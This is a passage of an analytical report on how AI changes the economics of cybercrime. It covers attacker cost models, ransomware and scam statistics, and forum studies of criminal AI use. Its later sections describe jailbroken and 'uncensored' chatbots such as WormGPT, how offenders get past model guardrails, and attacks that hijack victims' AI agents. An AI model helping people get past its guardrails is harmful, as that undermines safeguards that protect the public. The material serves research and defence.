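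Behind this is a model of any attack that costs something per target. Herley assumes that a fraction d of the population is viable, meaning that an attack on them would make money. Each viable target yields a net gain G, and each of the others costs the attacker C. The attacker can't see who is viable but can rank people by how promising they look. Attacking everybody pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

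If 1% of people are viable victims, for example, attacking everyone is profitable only if a success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise, the attacker has to be selective, which means missing some viable victims.

Rare victims are much harder to exploit than common ones. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times the cost of a failure. If one person in ten is viable, the attacker does best by targeting about a quarter of the population and reaches 82% of the viable people. If one in 100 is viable, the same attacker does best by targeting 1.6% of the population and reaches only 34% of the viable people. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold. Variety protects people in the same way. If the viable people in the second case belonged to 20 equal groups that each needed a different attack, the attacker would reach about 2%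 of them instead of 34%.

The attacker's skill at ranking people therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that 2,000 people in a population of 200 million are viable, or one in 100,000, and that a success earns 100 times what a failure costs. On Herley's assumptions, an attacker who can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time would go after about four of the 2,000. At 95% the number is about 70, and at 99% it is about 640.

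Lower costs have a similar effect. Herley doesn't work out this case, but by his formulas an attacker with 90% accuracy whose costs fell to an eighth would reach about 80 of the 2,000 people instead of four. An AI system might both improve accuracy, by reading people's public posts to judge who is promising, and lower costs, by handling the replies. If handling replies became cheap enough, scammers would have less reason to tell silly stories, and more people would receive believable ones.

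But 99% accuracy is hard to achieve. Herley compares the attacker's problem with medical screening. A mammogram is about 14 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with cancer as for one without. An attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts, when one person in 10,000 is viable, needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among viable people as among everyone else. Learning to recognise such a sign might take hundreds of known victims, which an attacker who can't yet find victims doesn't have. A language model already contains a lot of general information about people, which might partly solve this problem, but the attacker would still have to guess who can send the money.

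### The work-averse attacker

The economics are different for attacks on software flaws, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) takes a lot of work to write but little to reuse. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) ask when someone who already has a working exploit would bother with another.

If an exploit works at first on a fraction θ of N machines, and owners fix their machines at a steady rate λ, the number still open to attack after time t is

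N × θ × e^(−λt)

Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which owners could take more than six months to fix 90% of vulnerable systems. At that pace, an exploit that worked on a million machines would still work on at least 100,000 of them half a year later. The attacker does best to keep using it until the income from it has fallen enough to justify paying for a new one. That wait is longer if the new exploit is expensive, and shorter if it earns more per machine or works on many machines that the old one didn't.

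The model describes many uncoordinated attackers who take exploits from a shared pool, some of which can be rented. Allodi and colleagues assume that these attackers don't mind risk, care much more about money now than money later, and spend almost nothing on keeping an old exploit working. The model leaves out spies and other attackers who pick a few valuable targets and prepare carefully for each.

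The model leads to three main predictions. Mass attackers should use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second flaw in the same version gives them no new machines. They should prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and they should replace working exploits slowly, with gaps of more than 100 days.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million computers over up to three years. For pairs of attacks on the same computer, they checked whether both used the same flaw. Pairs that did were the most common kind in every category of software. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same flaw. Attacks on a second flaw in the same version of the software were generally rare, although the results for server software were mixed.

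Attackers made heavy use of two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, an apparent exception to the rule. But the code for one exploit was a rearranged copy of the other's, with different variable names. The second exploit had taken almost no work to write, so attackers had little reason to do without it.

That exception may be the best guide to what happens if AI makes exploits cheap. When the cost of a new exploit falls to zero in the model, the attacker could start using it at any time, even if it brought in little. Traditional security advice is based on this kind of attacker, who eventually uses every flaw. Allodi and colleagues suggest that defenders can sometimes block the one exploit in circulation instead of updating the whole program, but that advice depends on new exploits being expensive.

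The evidence for work aversion has weaknesses. The data come from one company's customers in 2013 or earlier, and the statistical model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were under attack. Allodi and colleagues mention two other possible reasons for the shortage of new exploits. Very few people may have been able to write them, though the number of competing sellers counts against this. Or attackers may have had trouble finding reliable suppliers for the other parts of an attack, in which case an AI system that wrote exploits would leave much of the problem unsolved.

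### Cybercrime as a start-up

The models discussed so far concern one attacker's decision, while the start-up account by Anderson and colleagues describes how a whole type of cybercrime grows in six stages. The theft of bank passwords with malware such as Zeus illustrates these stages.

1. Preconditions. Something has to make the crime possible. In this case, large numbers of people had to start banking online.
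2. Barriers to entry. The first criminals need some skill or resource that most people lack. Here they needed malware that could capture passwords, and somebody who could configure it.
3. Paths to scale. Criminals compete to find a way of growing beyond the first experiments. Botnets and hired specialists let password thieves work on thousands of accounts.
4. Bottlenecks. Something then slows the growth. Thieves ran short of mules long before they ran short of passwords.
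5. Weak defence. The crime keeps growing only while defenders are absent or ineffective. The thief, the bank and the mule may all be in different countries, which makes things hard for the police.
6. Saturation. Growth finally reaches a hard limit, for instance because too many criminals are competing for the same victims or the same mules.

AI helps most obviously with the second stage, and it may open new paths to scale in the third. It would have helped password thieves less at the fourth. A program that stole twice as many passwords would not have doubled their income, because they couldn't empty most of the accounts they could already access. The limiting stage can also change. If AI made mules easier to recruit, perhaps by writing convincing job offers, the number of stolen passwords might again limit the thieves' income.

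Anderson and colleagues say that their approach may help predict which new crimes will succeed. It works better as a checklist than as a forecast, since it doesn't show how long a stage will last or how high the final limit will be. It does give a reason to expect many new crimes to fail because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, a criminal with a new idea has no protection from predatory rivals, and news of what works spreads poorly.

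Saturation can reduce criminals' income even when nobody is stopping them. Each newcomer who targets the same people leaves fewer viable victims for the others, and in Herley's model a small drop in the number of viable victims can greatly reduce an attacker's income. Heavy use of one trick also teaches people to recognise it. Hughes and colleagues report that saturation already seems to limit some AI-assisted crime.

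### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An extortionist has a 10% chance of success and keeps $30,000 after laundering if the attack succeeds, so each attempt brings in $3,000 on average. An attempt costs $4,000 before AI and $500 with it. An ideological attacker with $20,000 to spend makes the same kind of intrusion at the same cost, but to disrupt the victim rather than collect a ransom.

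| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $4,000 | $500 |
| Extortionist's average result | −$1,000 | +$2,500 |
| Ideological attacker's attempts | 5 | 40 |
| Ideological attacker's average number of successes | 0.5 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one success | 41% | 99% |

AI makes a previously unprofitable attack profitable for the extortionist, as long as R is above $5,000. At $5,000 the attack only breaks even, because a 10% chance of that amount is worth $500, the cost of an attempt.

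Competition could push R down that far. Suppose that the victims of this scheme can pay $300,000 a month between them. With 100 attempts a month, ten succeed and each brings in $30,000. With 600 attempts, 60 succeed and each brings in $5,000, so another attacker would have no reason to join. The criminals as a group collect no more than before, but they break into six times as many organisations. Saturation can therefore limit the criminals' income while the damage to victims keeps growing.

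The number of attempts the ideological attacker makes doesn't depend on R. If every victim refused to pay, the extortionist would give up, but the ideological attacker would still make 40 attempts. If AI had cut the cost only to $3,200, the extortionist would still lose $200 an attempt and stay away, while the ideological attacker could afford a sixth attempt. Cheaper attacks matter to a profit-driven attacker when they turn a loss into a profit or make an attack more profitable than the alternatives. An ideological attacker who is short of money can use any saving large enough to pay for another attempt.

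Both halves of the example are oversimplified. The 99% figure is right only if the 40 attempts succeed or fail independently, which they wouldn't if all the targets had the same good defence. An ideological attacker may be short of volunteers or suitable targets rather than money, or may stop after one success that makes the news.

Profit-driven attackers have budgets as well. Since gangs live off their profits, a run of bad luck can bankrupt one even if its method would be profitable in the long run. Herley describes an attack that costs $20 and works once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. If each attempt cost $2.50 instead, the chance would be about 2%. So AI could also lower the cost of each attempt enough for small gangs to use attacks that rarely succeed.

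### More attackers and perhaps fewer suppliers

If AI makes attacks cheaper or more effective, more people have a reason to become criminals, and existing gangs have a reason to try crimes they used to lack the skills for. Both the number of attackers and the number of attacks per attacker could therefore grow, although newcomers would compete with other attackers for victims.

AI's effect on the businesses that sell tools and services to criminals is less obvious. When a gang sells a ransomware service but gets the phishing, malware and victim support from three suppliers, the service is only as reliable as the worst of them. AI might let the gang do some of these jobs itself, starting with the chats in which it explains to victims how to pay. Gangs that had brought the work in-house would compete with one another, and buyers would choose the most reliable product. Weaker sellers would leave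 the market or join stronger ones, which could result in a few large suppliers with many small customers.

This argument for concentration rests on economic theory rather than data, and it assumes that buyers can tell which product is reliable. That assumption is doubtful, because criminals can't sue a seller or trust its advertising. AI could also reduce concentration, because someone who can get a working tool from an ordinary AI model may not need a criminal supplier. Lusthaus describes a trade that already includes both open marketplaces and groups organised much like firms, so both outcomes may coexist. Hughes and colleagues consider a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a package that would let one person run what now takes several criminal services. Operators would depend less on one another, but they might all depend on the package's seller.

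Police would find a few large suppliers more easily than hundreds of small ones, and shutting down a large one would affect more attackers. It would probably do little to stop attackers who had built their own tools.

### Where the models can go wrong

The models assume that attackers know roughly what an attack will earn, but Herley shows that they could misjudge this badly. In one example, an attacker believes that one person in 1,000 is a viable target, that a success earns 100 times the cost of a failure, and that he can identify viable targets with 99% accuracy. If the true figures are one in 10,000, 20 times and 90%, he has overestimated his earnings by a factor of nearly 7,000. His only good way to check is to try, because rival criminals won't share their results.

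Beginners have particular reason to be too optimistic about profits. Collier and colleagues note that the police and the media tend to describe cybercrime as sophisticated work with massive payouts. People who believe this may start attacks that lose money. Most would presumably give up, but if new people keep replacing them, an unprofitable attack can stay common for years. Excitement about AI could attract more such people even where AI doesn't make the attack profitable. The profit condition therefore better predicts which methods experienced criminals will keep than which ones anybody will try.

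Attackers can also have more than one motive. The extortionist in the worked example loses $1,000 per attempt before AI, but someone who valued the excitement, or hurting a company he hates, at $1,500 would attack anyway. Allodi and colleagues allow for such motives by letting the attacker's reward include praise on hacker forums. This makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because almost any attack is rational for someone who enjoys it enough.

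AI may change p and R as well as c. An intrusion usually needs several steps to work in a row, so improvements multiply. If five steps each work 63% of the time, the whole attack works about 10% of the time. Making one step certain to work would raise that to 16%, while raising all five to 80% would bring it to 33%. At 33%, the extortionist in the example would earn about $5,800 per attempt even at the old cost of $4,000. Defenders can use AI too, and if they made each step a little less likely to work, p would fall just as quickly.

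R could rise if AI read through stolen files and found the insurance policy or the secret that the victim would pay most to protect, and researchers have begun to test such tailored extortion in the laboratory. R is the hardest of the three numbers to forecast, as Herley's own work shows. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he reviewed what a criminal could steal from ordinary internet users and judged bank passwords the best of it, but still "not very good". He mentioned ransomware in one sentence, as a possibility that worked best against people without proper backups. Gangs then turned to companies and to data extortion. The profit condition still held, but R had become thousands of times larger for reasons that had little to do with the cost of breaking in.

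## What payment, loss and exploitation figures show

R, the money an attacker keeps, is hard to forecast, but several organisations estimate criminals' income after the attacks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so figures from 2022 onwards cover the period when AI tools reached ordinary users, including criminals. Few of these figures are designed to measure AI's effect, and all of them are very incomplete.

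### Ransom totals

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, identifies addresses that belong to ransomware gangs and adds up the payments they receive. It first put the total for 2023 at $1.1 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025.

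These totals are minimums because Chainalysis can count only the addresses it has found so far, as Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025) points out. Chainalysis later raised its 2022 total by 24%, and its 2024 total has also grown from an initial $813 million. The reported 8% fall in 2025 is therefore doubtful, since it compares a 2024 total that has had a year of revisions with a first estimate for 2025. First estimates rose by just under 1%, from $813 million to $820 million, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million.

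FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, uses reports that banks and other financial firms file with the US government. FinCEN (2025) also found a peak of about $1.1 billion in 2023, from 1,512 incidents. The total was 77% higher than in 2022, and incidents fell slightly to 1,476 in 2024. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but the close match is probably partly luck, because FinCEN relies on these US reports while Chainalysis looks at payments worldwide.

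Ransom income jumped in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and has been lower since, even though AI models have improved greatly. Both changes are weak evidence about whether AI helped the gangs. Income rose in 2023 from a low base, because 2022 had been a slow year for ransomware. In the years since, police and sanctions have hit gangs and their hosting companies, and victims have got better at recovering, so income might have fallen further without AI.

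Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a company's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. The firm attributes the drop to a glut of cheap access, which it says came from automation, AI-assisted tools and infostealers. Ransom income did not rise as access got cheaper, which suggests that access was not the main constraint on extortion. However, logins with wide control over a network still sell at a premium, so the glut may consist mostly of access that few gangs want. Access was also a small expense for gangs. The brokers who sell it received about $14 million in traced payments in 2025, less than 2% of what the gangs collected.

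### Fewer victims pay

Victims' willingness to pay is a more likely constraint. Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, reports what share of its clients pay. The rate was around 85% in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives the rates since 2024:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
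|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| 2025 | 27% | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 2026 | 23% | 19% | | |

Coveware warns that its cases are not a representative sample. It generally advises against paying, so its clients are probably less likely to pay than other victims. Surveys show much higher rates. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the four-year average. That figure excludes victims whose files were only stolen. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* found that 59% paid, down from 69% the year before and 78% in 2024. Many of the organisations it surveyed had been attacked several times, which gave them several chances to pay. Payment rates clearly declined in two of the three sources, but it remains uncertain whether a fifth of victims pay or half.

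Payment sizes are also hard to summarise. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that the median payment among Coveware's clients fell by 65% in a single quarter, to $140,000, and the average by 66%, to about $377,000. In the second quarter of 2026, the median was $150,000 but the average was $1,880,612, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Nine payments of $150,000 and one of $17.5 million would produce almost exactly these figures. Much of the gap between the median and the average came from Silent Ransom, a gang that steals confidential files from law firms. Its campaign was the quarter's most lucrative and relied heavily on direct contact with people at the firms. Members phone employees while posing as IT support, and some have walked into law offices and copied the files in person.

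Attackers who only steal data rarely get paid, although Silent Ransom has succeeded this way. Only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when the attacker had stolen data without locking anything. This is hard to reconcile with Europol's observation that many companies are more willing to pay for secrecy than for recovery, unless the few who pay for secrecy pay a lot.

Victims also have good reason to doubt that payment buys secrecy. When police took down LockBit in 2024, they found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but then a second group showed it had samples of the data and demanded more money. An AI system that finds a victim's most damaging document is little help to an extortionist if nobody believes the document will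 be deleted after payment.

### Counting the attacks

The number of attacks is more uncertain than the money. Chainalysis cites a 50% rise in the number of victims that gangs claimed on their leak sites in 2025. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, found that ransomware attacks grew 8% that year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026).

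Leak sites mostly leave out victims who pay quickly and include some false claims. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* mentions that more names may also be appearing because fewer victims pay. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies a year and list every one that refuses. If the share that pays drops from 30% to 24%, roughly the change in Coveware's average between 2024 and 2025, the list grows from 700 names to 760, a 9% rise with no additional attacks. More refusals could therefore explain some of the 50% rise, but probably not most of it.

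The same problem affects Chainalysis's estimate of the share of victims who pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts that estimate at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. Chainalysis connects the low rate to the surge in claimed victims, so false and repeated claims would make the rate look lower than it is. Coveware's rate fell by only a few percentage points in the same period.

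The trade has also split into smaller groups. Chainalysis mentions a count of 85 active extortion groups. Lone attackers and very small teams accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, more than any named gang. By some economic reasoning, AI should have the opposite effect and concentrate the trade among fewer suppliers. But police action against the largest gangs would explain the split at least as well as AI tools would.

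### Scams bring in more than ransoms

The FBI counts losses that people report to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3. The total rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.877 billion in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. The following figures for 2025 combine the complaint counts from IC3 (2026) with losses from an IC3 brochure and CyberScoop:

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
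|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | about $118,000 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | about $44,000 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122.5 million | about $1,400 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32.3 million | about $8,900 |

On these figures, investment scams cost victims more than 260 times as much as ransomware, but the ransomware figure is far too low. Its average of $8,900 per complaint is implausibly small next to Coveware's median payment of $150,000. Some victims presumably report an attack without giving a sum, and others never contact the FBI. Security Point Break (2026) also repeats the FBI's warning that reported losses can understate the disruption from attacks on critical infrastructure.

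Scams still take in far more money than ransomware when a better ransomware figure is used. Chainalysis's worldwide ransomware total for 2025 is 25 times the FBI's, but it is less than a tenth of the $8.6 billion that investment scammers took from people who complained to the FBI. Individual scammers do not necessarily earn more than individual ransomware criminals, since nobody knows how many people share that money.

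Criminals' income is a rough measure of what scam victims lose, but a ransomware attack can cost its victim far more than the ransom. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries, and Chainalysis cites an estimate of £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) for the damage. That is three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. MGM Resorts refused to pay its attackers in 2023 and estimated the damage at more than $100 million.

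Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million, but survey averages like this are easily skewed. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley show how a few answers can determine an entire estimate. If 1,000 people answer a survey on behalf of 200 million adults, each answer represents 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimated national total. Nobody can report a negative loss, so no opposite error cancels out an exaggeration.

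Scam complaints rose while AI tools were spreading, though not steadily. Complaints about fake technical support fell from 37,560 in 2023 to 36,002 in 2024, then rose to 47,794 in 2025. Complaints about credit card and cheque fraud fell from 13,718 to 12,876, then rose to about 18,750 over the same years, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). Complaints of all kinds rose by about 17% in 2025, so part of the increase may be because more people knew where to complain.

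The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to ScamVerify, a company that sells scam detection. That is about 4% of all reported losses. Even if none of those crimes would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion rise since 2024. But the count depends on whether victims thought AI was involved. Someone who believed a cloned voice might never find out that it was fake, while another victim might blame AI for an ordinary scam.

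### What intruders want

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security incidents. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches, at organisations in 145 countries. Money was a motive in 88% of breaches and espionage in 13%, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some attackers have both motives. Ransomware featured in 48% of breaches (Rowe, *Data breach investigations report*, 2026).

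These shares can change sharply from year to year within one industry. ASIS International (2025) reports that espionage rose from 3% to 20% of manufacturing breaches in Verizon's previous edition. A few spying campaigns could cause such a jump, and so could a change in which companies supply Verizon with cases. A shift of a few percentage points in the overall split would therefore be weak evidence of whether AI had changed who attacks.

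Verizon's figures probably also overstate the share of attacks carried out for profit, because an extortionist has to contact the victim, while a successful spy may never appear in any statistics. The figures can also miss hacktivism, since a DDoS attack that takes a government website offline exposes no data and so does not count as a breach.

Verizon also found that most samples of malware written with AI reproduced what known malware already did, and fewer than 2.5% used new or rare techniques. This fits Hughes and colleagues' argument that the criminal underground mostly adapts existing technology.

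### Twice as many software flaws

AI has had a more visible effect on the number of known software flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

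The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total rose from fewer than 50,000 to 100,000, so the number exploited about doubled, from under 700 to 1,400. If a fixed supply of people able to write exploits had been the limit, the number exploited would have stayed the same and the share would have halved to 0.7%. AI may have made exploits easier to write, though security firms may also have become better at noticing attacks.

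The number of exploited flaws can double without the number of victims doubling. In Allodi and colleagues' model, a mass attacker who can already exploit one flaw in a version of a program reaches no new machines by exploiting a second flaw in that version. A flaw that one spy used once also counts the same as a flaw that criminals used against thousands of companies.

Defenders were falling behind before the 2026 surge in new flaws. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's figures in Insurance Journal (2026). Exploited flaws now account for 31% of the incidents that Verizon analysed, and stolen or misused passwords for 13%. But among Coveware's extortion cases, attacks through software flaws declined in the second quarter of 2026, and phishing and other deception became the most common method. As of mid-2026, the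 surge had not made software flaws the usual way in for these extortionists.

### AI's share of ransomware

AI's role in ransomware looks much larger in headlines than in these figures. A 2025 paper from MIT Sloan, a business school, linked 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, but security professionals rejected the figure. In October 2026, CBS News reported a similar number in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*.

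The 84% comes from the Semperis survey. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the respondents as 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. CBS gives the figure as 84% of attacks in its headline, but as 84% of surveyed victims in its first sentence. These measures differ because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. A company that saw AI in only one of five attacks would still count as an AI victim.

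"Linked to AI" also seems to cover both attacks that use AI and attacks on the victims' own AI. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' AI agents or systems. Those figures add up to 84%, so the headline number is probably their sum. If so, more than half of it consists of attacks on the victims' AI, which may not require the attacker to use any AI tools of their own. An attacker could, for example, hijack a company's AI assistant to read its files.

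Even the 40% figure depends on what victims could tell about their attackers, and a phishing email or ransom note doesn't reliably show whether a language model wrote it. AI use can also be trivial. According to SANS (2026), early signs of ransomware gangs adopting AI included AI-generated logos on their leak sites.

Other answers in the survey are surprisingly high too. 19% of victims reported a physical intrusion by attackers, and 23% reported swatting, a false emergency call made to send police to someone's home. Coveware reports that Silent Ransom has visited law offices, but describes this as an especially aggressive tactic. If the survey overstates physical intrusions, it could easily overstate the use of AI, which is harder to recognise.

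Semperis has a commercial interest in some of these results. It calls itself an "identity-driven cyber resilience and crisis response company", and its survey finds that 87% of attacks compromised the systems that manage users' identities (Semperis, 2026). Proofpoint, another security company, surveyed 953 security professionals, and 65% of those whose organisations had been victims said that AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint (2026) concludes that companies need to protect people, identities and communications, which is the kind of protection it sells. A commercial interest influences which questions a company asks and which answers it publicises, though it doesn't make the figures false.

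In November 2026, Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, called ransomware "pretty stagnant and boring" over the past couple of years (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). Gangs had used AI mainly to work faster, for example to find the most valuable files or handle the start of a negotiation, while the overall process stayed the same. This account fits the flat ransom totals better than the 84% figure does. McArdle nevertheless expects AI to transform ransomware in 2027, partly by making it easier for gangs to sort stolen data and sell it to other criminals, which would bring in money even when victims refuse to pay.

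## What studies of criminal forums find about AI use

Criminals' conversations show more about their day-to-day use of AI than income figures do. Offenders use online forums to sell tools, ask for help, boast and complain, and researchers have archived their posts for years. Two studies from 2026 searched such archives for discussion of AI. Both found plenty of curiosity and experimenting, but little sign that AI had changed how most cybercrime works.

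### How the researchers chose what to read

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts going back over 15 years. It covers forums about general hacking, search-engine fraud, videogame cheating, romance scams and easy money. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 matching threads (an opening post and its replies) that began after October 2022, with data up to 10 December 2025. Many of these threads probably have little to do with AI, because a single post containing the word "model" was enough to include a whole thread.

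Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely and sorted them by theme. They picked 300 at random and 300 from across the archive's topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603 as being about AI coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About 80% of the model's selections were relevant, but they entirely missed the far more common uses of AI that appeared in the other samples. Someone who read only those selections would probably have concluded that criminals use AI mainly to write code.

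Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, covered a shorter period, from January to July 2025. Working with Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums, they used its AI search tool to find 12,707 threads and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. They left out threads about pornographic images, automated cryptocurrency investing and bare lists of AI tools. Their sample is smaller than that of Hughes and colleagues, who used forums anyone can join, but it includes some forums that vet their members, such as Exploit and XSS. Nearly a third of the conversations showed a high level of technical expertise.

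### A crime gang in a box

Hughes and colleagues compare what they read with two scenarios, which they treat as the upper and lower limits of what AI might do to cybercrime.

They call the high-end scenario the Stand-Alone Complex, after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, the crime gang in a box becomes a real product, with AI agents doing most of the work while the buyer collects the income. People would still have some work to do, because home-made tools break and police and technology companies would keep interfering. Buyers would also fight one another for the same infected computers, hosting and customers.

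The lower scenario is Vibercrime, named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and accepting the code an AI model writes without thinking much about how it works. In this scenario, criminals take up coding assistants just as other programmers do. Skilled coders get a bit faster and can look after more projects, while beginners flood the market with fragile products they don't understand and can't repair. The kinds of criminal business and the ways they make money stay the same.

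The posts up to the end of 2025 were much closer to Vibercrime, though even the large influx of newly capable beginners had not happened.

### WormGPT and its successors

The best-known criminal AI products are chatbots that supposedly answer requests that ordinary ones refuse. The most famous is WormGPT, which went on sale in July 2023. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 such services from 2023. Criminals sold 14 of them on underground markets, and the other 198 were on public websites that host custom chatbots.

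The sums spent on criminal chatbots were small. Subscriptions cost up to $199 a month, and the two cryptocurrency addresses that Lin and colleagues linked to WormGPT received $28,325 in just under two months. Conti paid its 16 reverse engineers more per month than those addresses took in. Some of the chatbots did write working malware that antivirus scanners missed, but buyers could not count on getting a working service. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never got access to any of them. Of the nine services they did obtain, only four still worked by March 2024. Three of the others had stopped because OpenAI retired the older models they depended on.

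Many of these sellers had added little to somebody else's model. When the apparent developers of one much-publicised service left the market, they called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and wrote that anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found long threads speculating about these chatbots, and many requests for free access, but no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with them. They think much of the talk was a shared pastime, like installing Kali Linux, an operating system popular with hackers, to feel like a hacker.

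By 2025, forum users were discussing legal AI tools more than criminal ones. Dupont and colleagues found 61 conversations that mentioned legal tools, 32 of which mentioned ChatGPT. Another 50 conversations discussed 27 criminal products. WormGPT came up in 13 of those 50, while 21 of the 27 products came up only once or twice. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a keyword search of three forums that returned 16,106 listings, of which only 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of the 32 promoted applications such as WormGPT. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to set up an uncensored model at home, which is a problem for anyone trying to sell one.

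Sellers still advertise AI services for crime. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix found someone marketing MessiahGPT in August 2026 as a source of ransomware and phishing kits. A month later, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Sophos had found a similar subscription service called Luciferus. Such advertisements could mean that customers want these products, or only that the forums always have new members who haven't been cheated yet.

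### Why beginners gained so little

Forum members who could already program got the most out of AI coding. They asked chatbots about error messages and syntax, which they would otherwise have looked up, and much of their praise was for help with day jobs and hobbies. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Others warned that someone who can't read code won't know which part has broken or how to ask the chatbot to fix it.

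Beginners who tried to make malware with AI could expect ridicule. In early 2025, one user posted instructions for using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to hide known malware from Windows' antivirus program. Another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could work an hour a day. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of forum members using AI to find new software flaws. AI can find such flaws, as the surge in 2026 showed, so the limit was the forum members' skill or interest.

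Beginners can also get tools without using AI. Most cybercrime relies on scripts, templates and exploits that someone else wrote, which forum users sell, or give away once they become less effective. If a working script costs $50, an AI model that writes an equally good one saves a beginner at most $50, even if writing it by hand would have taken months. Other forum users can also tell the beginner whether the script worked for them. AI would help more with a tool that nobody sells, but a beginner is unlikely to know what that tool should do.

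Chatbots have not replaced forums as a place to learn cybercrime. Newcomers want company and a reputation as well as information. When one forum added AI features, a member complained that nobody had asked for "AI garbage". Another, annoyed by machine-written posts, said he came for human interaction. Hughes and colleagues conclude that fears that chatbots will teach people to hack are overstated, because people mostly learn cybercrime from one another.

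These obstacles may not last. Beginners mainly struggled to tell good code from bad, and they would need less judgment if a model could reliably test and repair its own work. But ready-made scripts would still be cheap, and most of these businesses were never limited by their ability to write code.

### What guardrails cost an offender

Forum members found early chatbots fairly easy to jailbreak. By late 2024 they complained that methods had become hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. Many turned to models they could download and run themselves. A jailbreak for such a model keeps working, since no company can change the copy on the user's computer. But these models were slower and less capable, and good ones needed expensive hardware. On XSS, one member told others they would never get even 1% of the power of a commercial model from a "gamer rig".

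A guardrail can be useful even if a determined person can get past it. If, for example, a new jailbreak takes five hours to find and works for a week, someone who needs one phishing email spends those five hours once, but someone running an automated service has to spend them every week and placate customers whenever the service stops. Hughes and colleagues argue that guardrails did not stop motivated individuals but did make it hard to build anything large on a jailbroken model.

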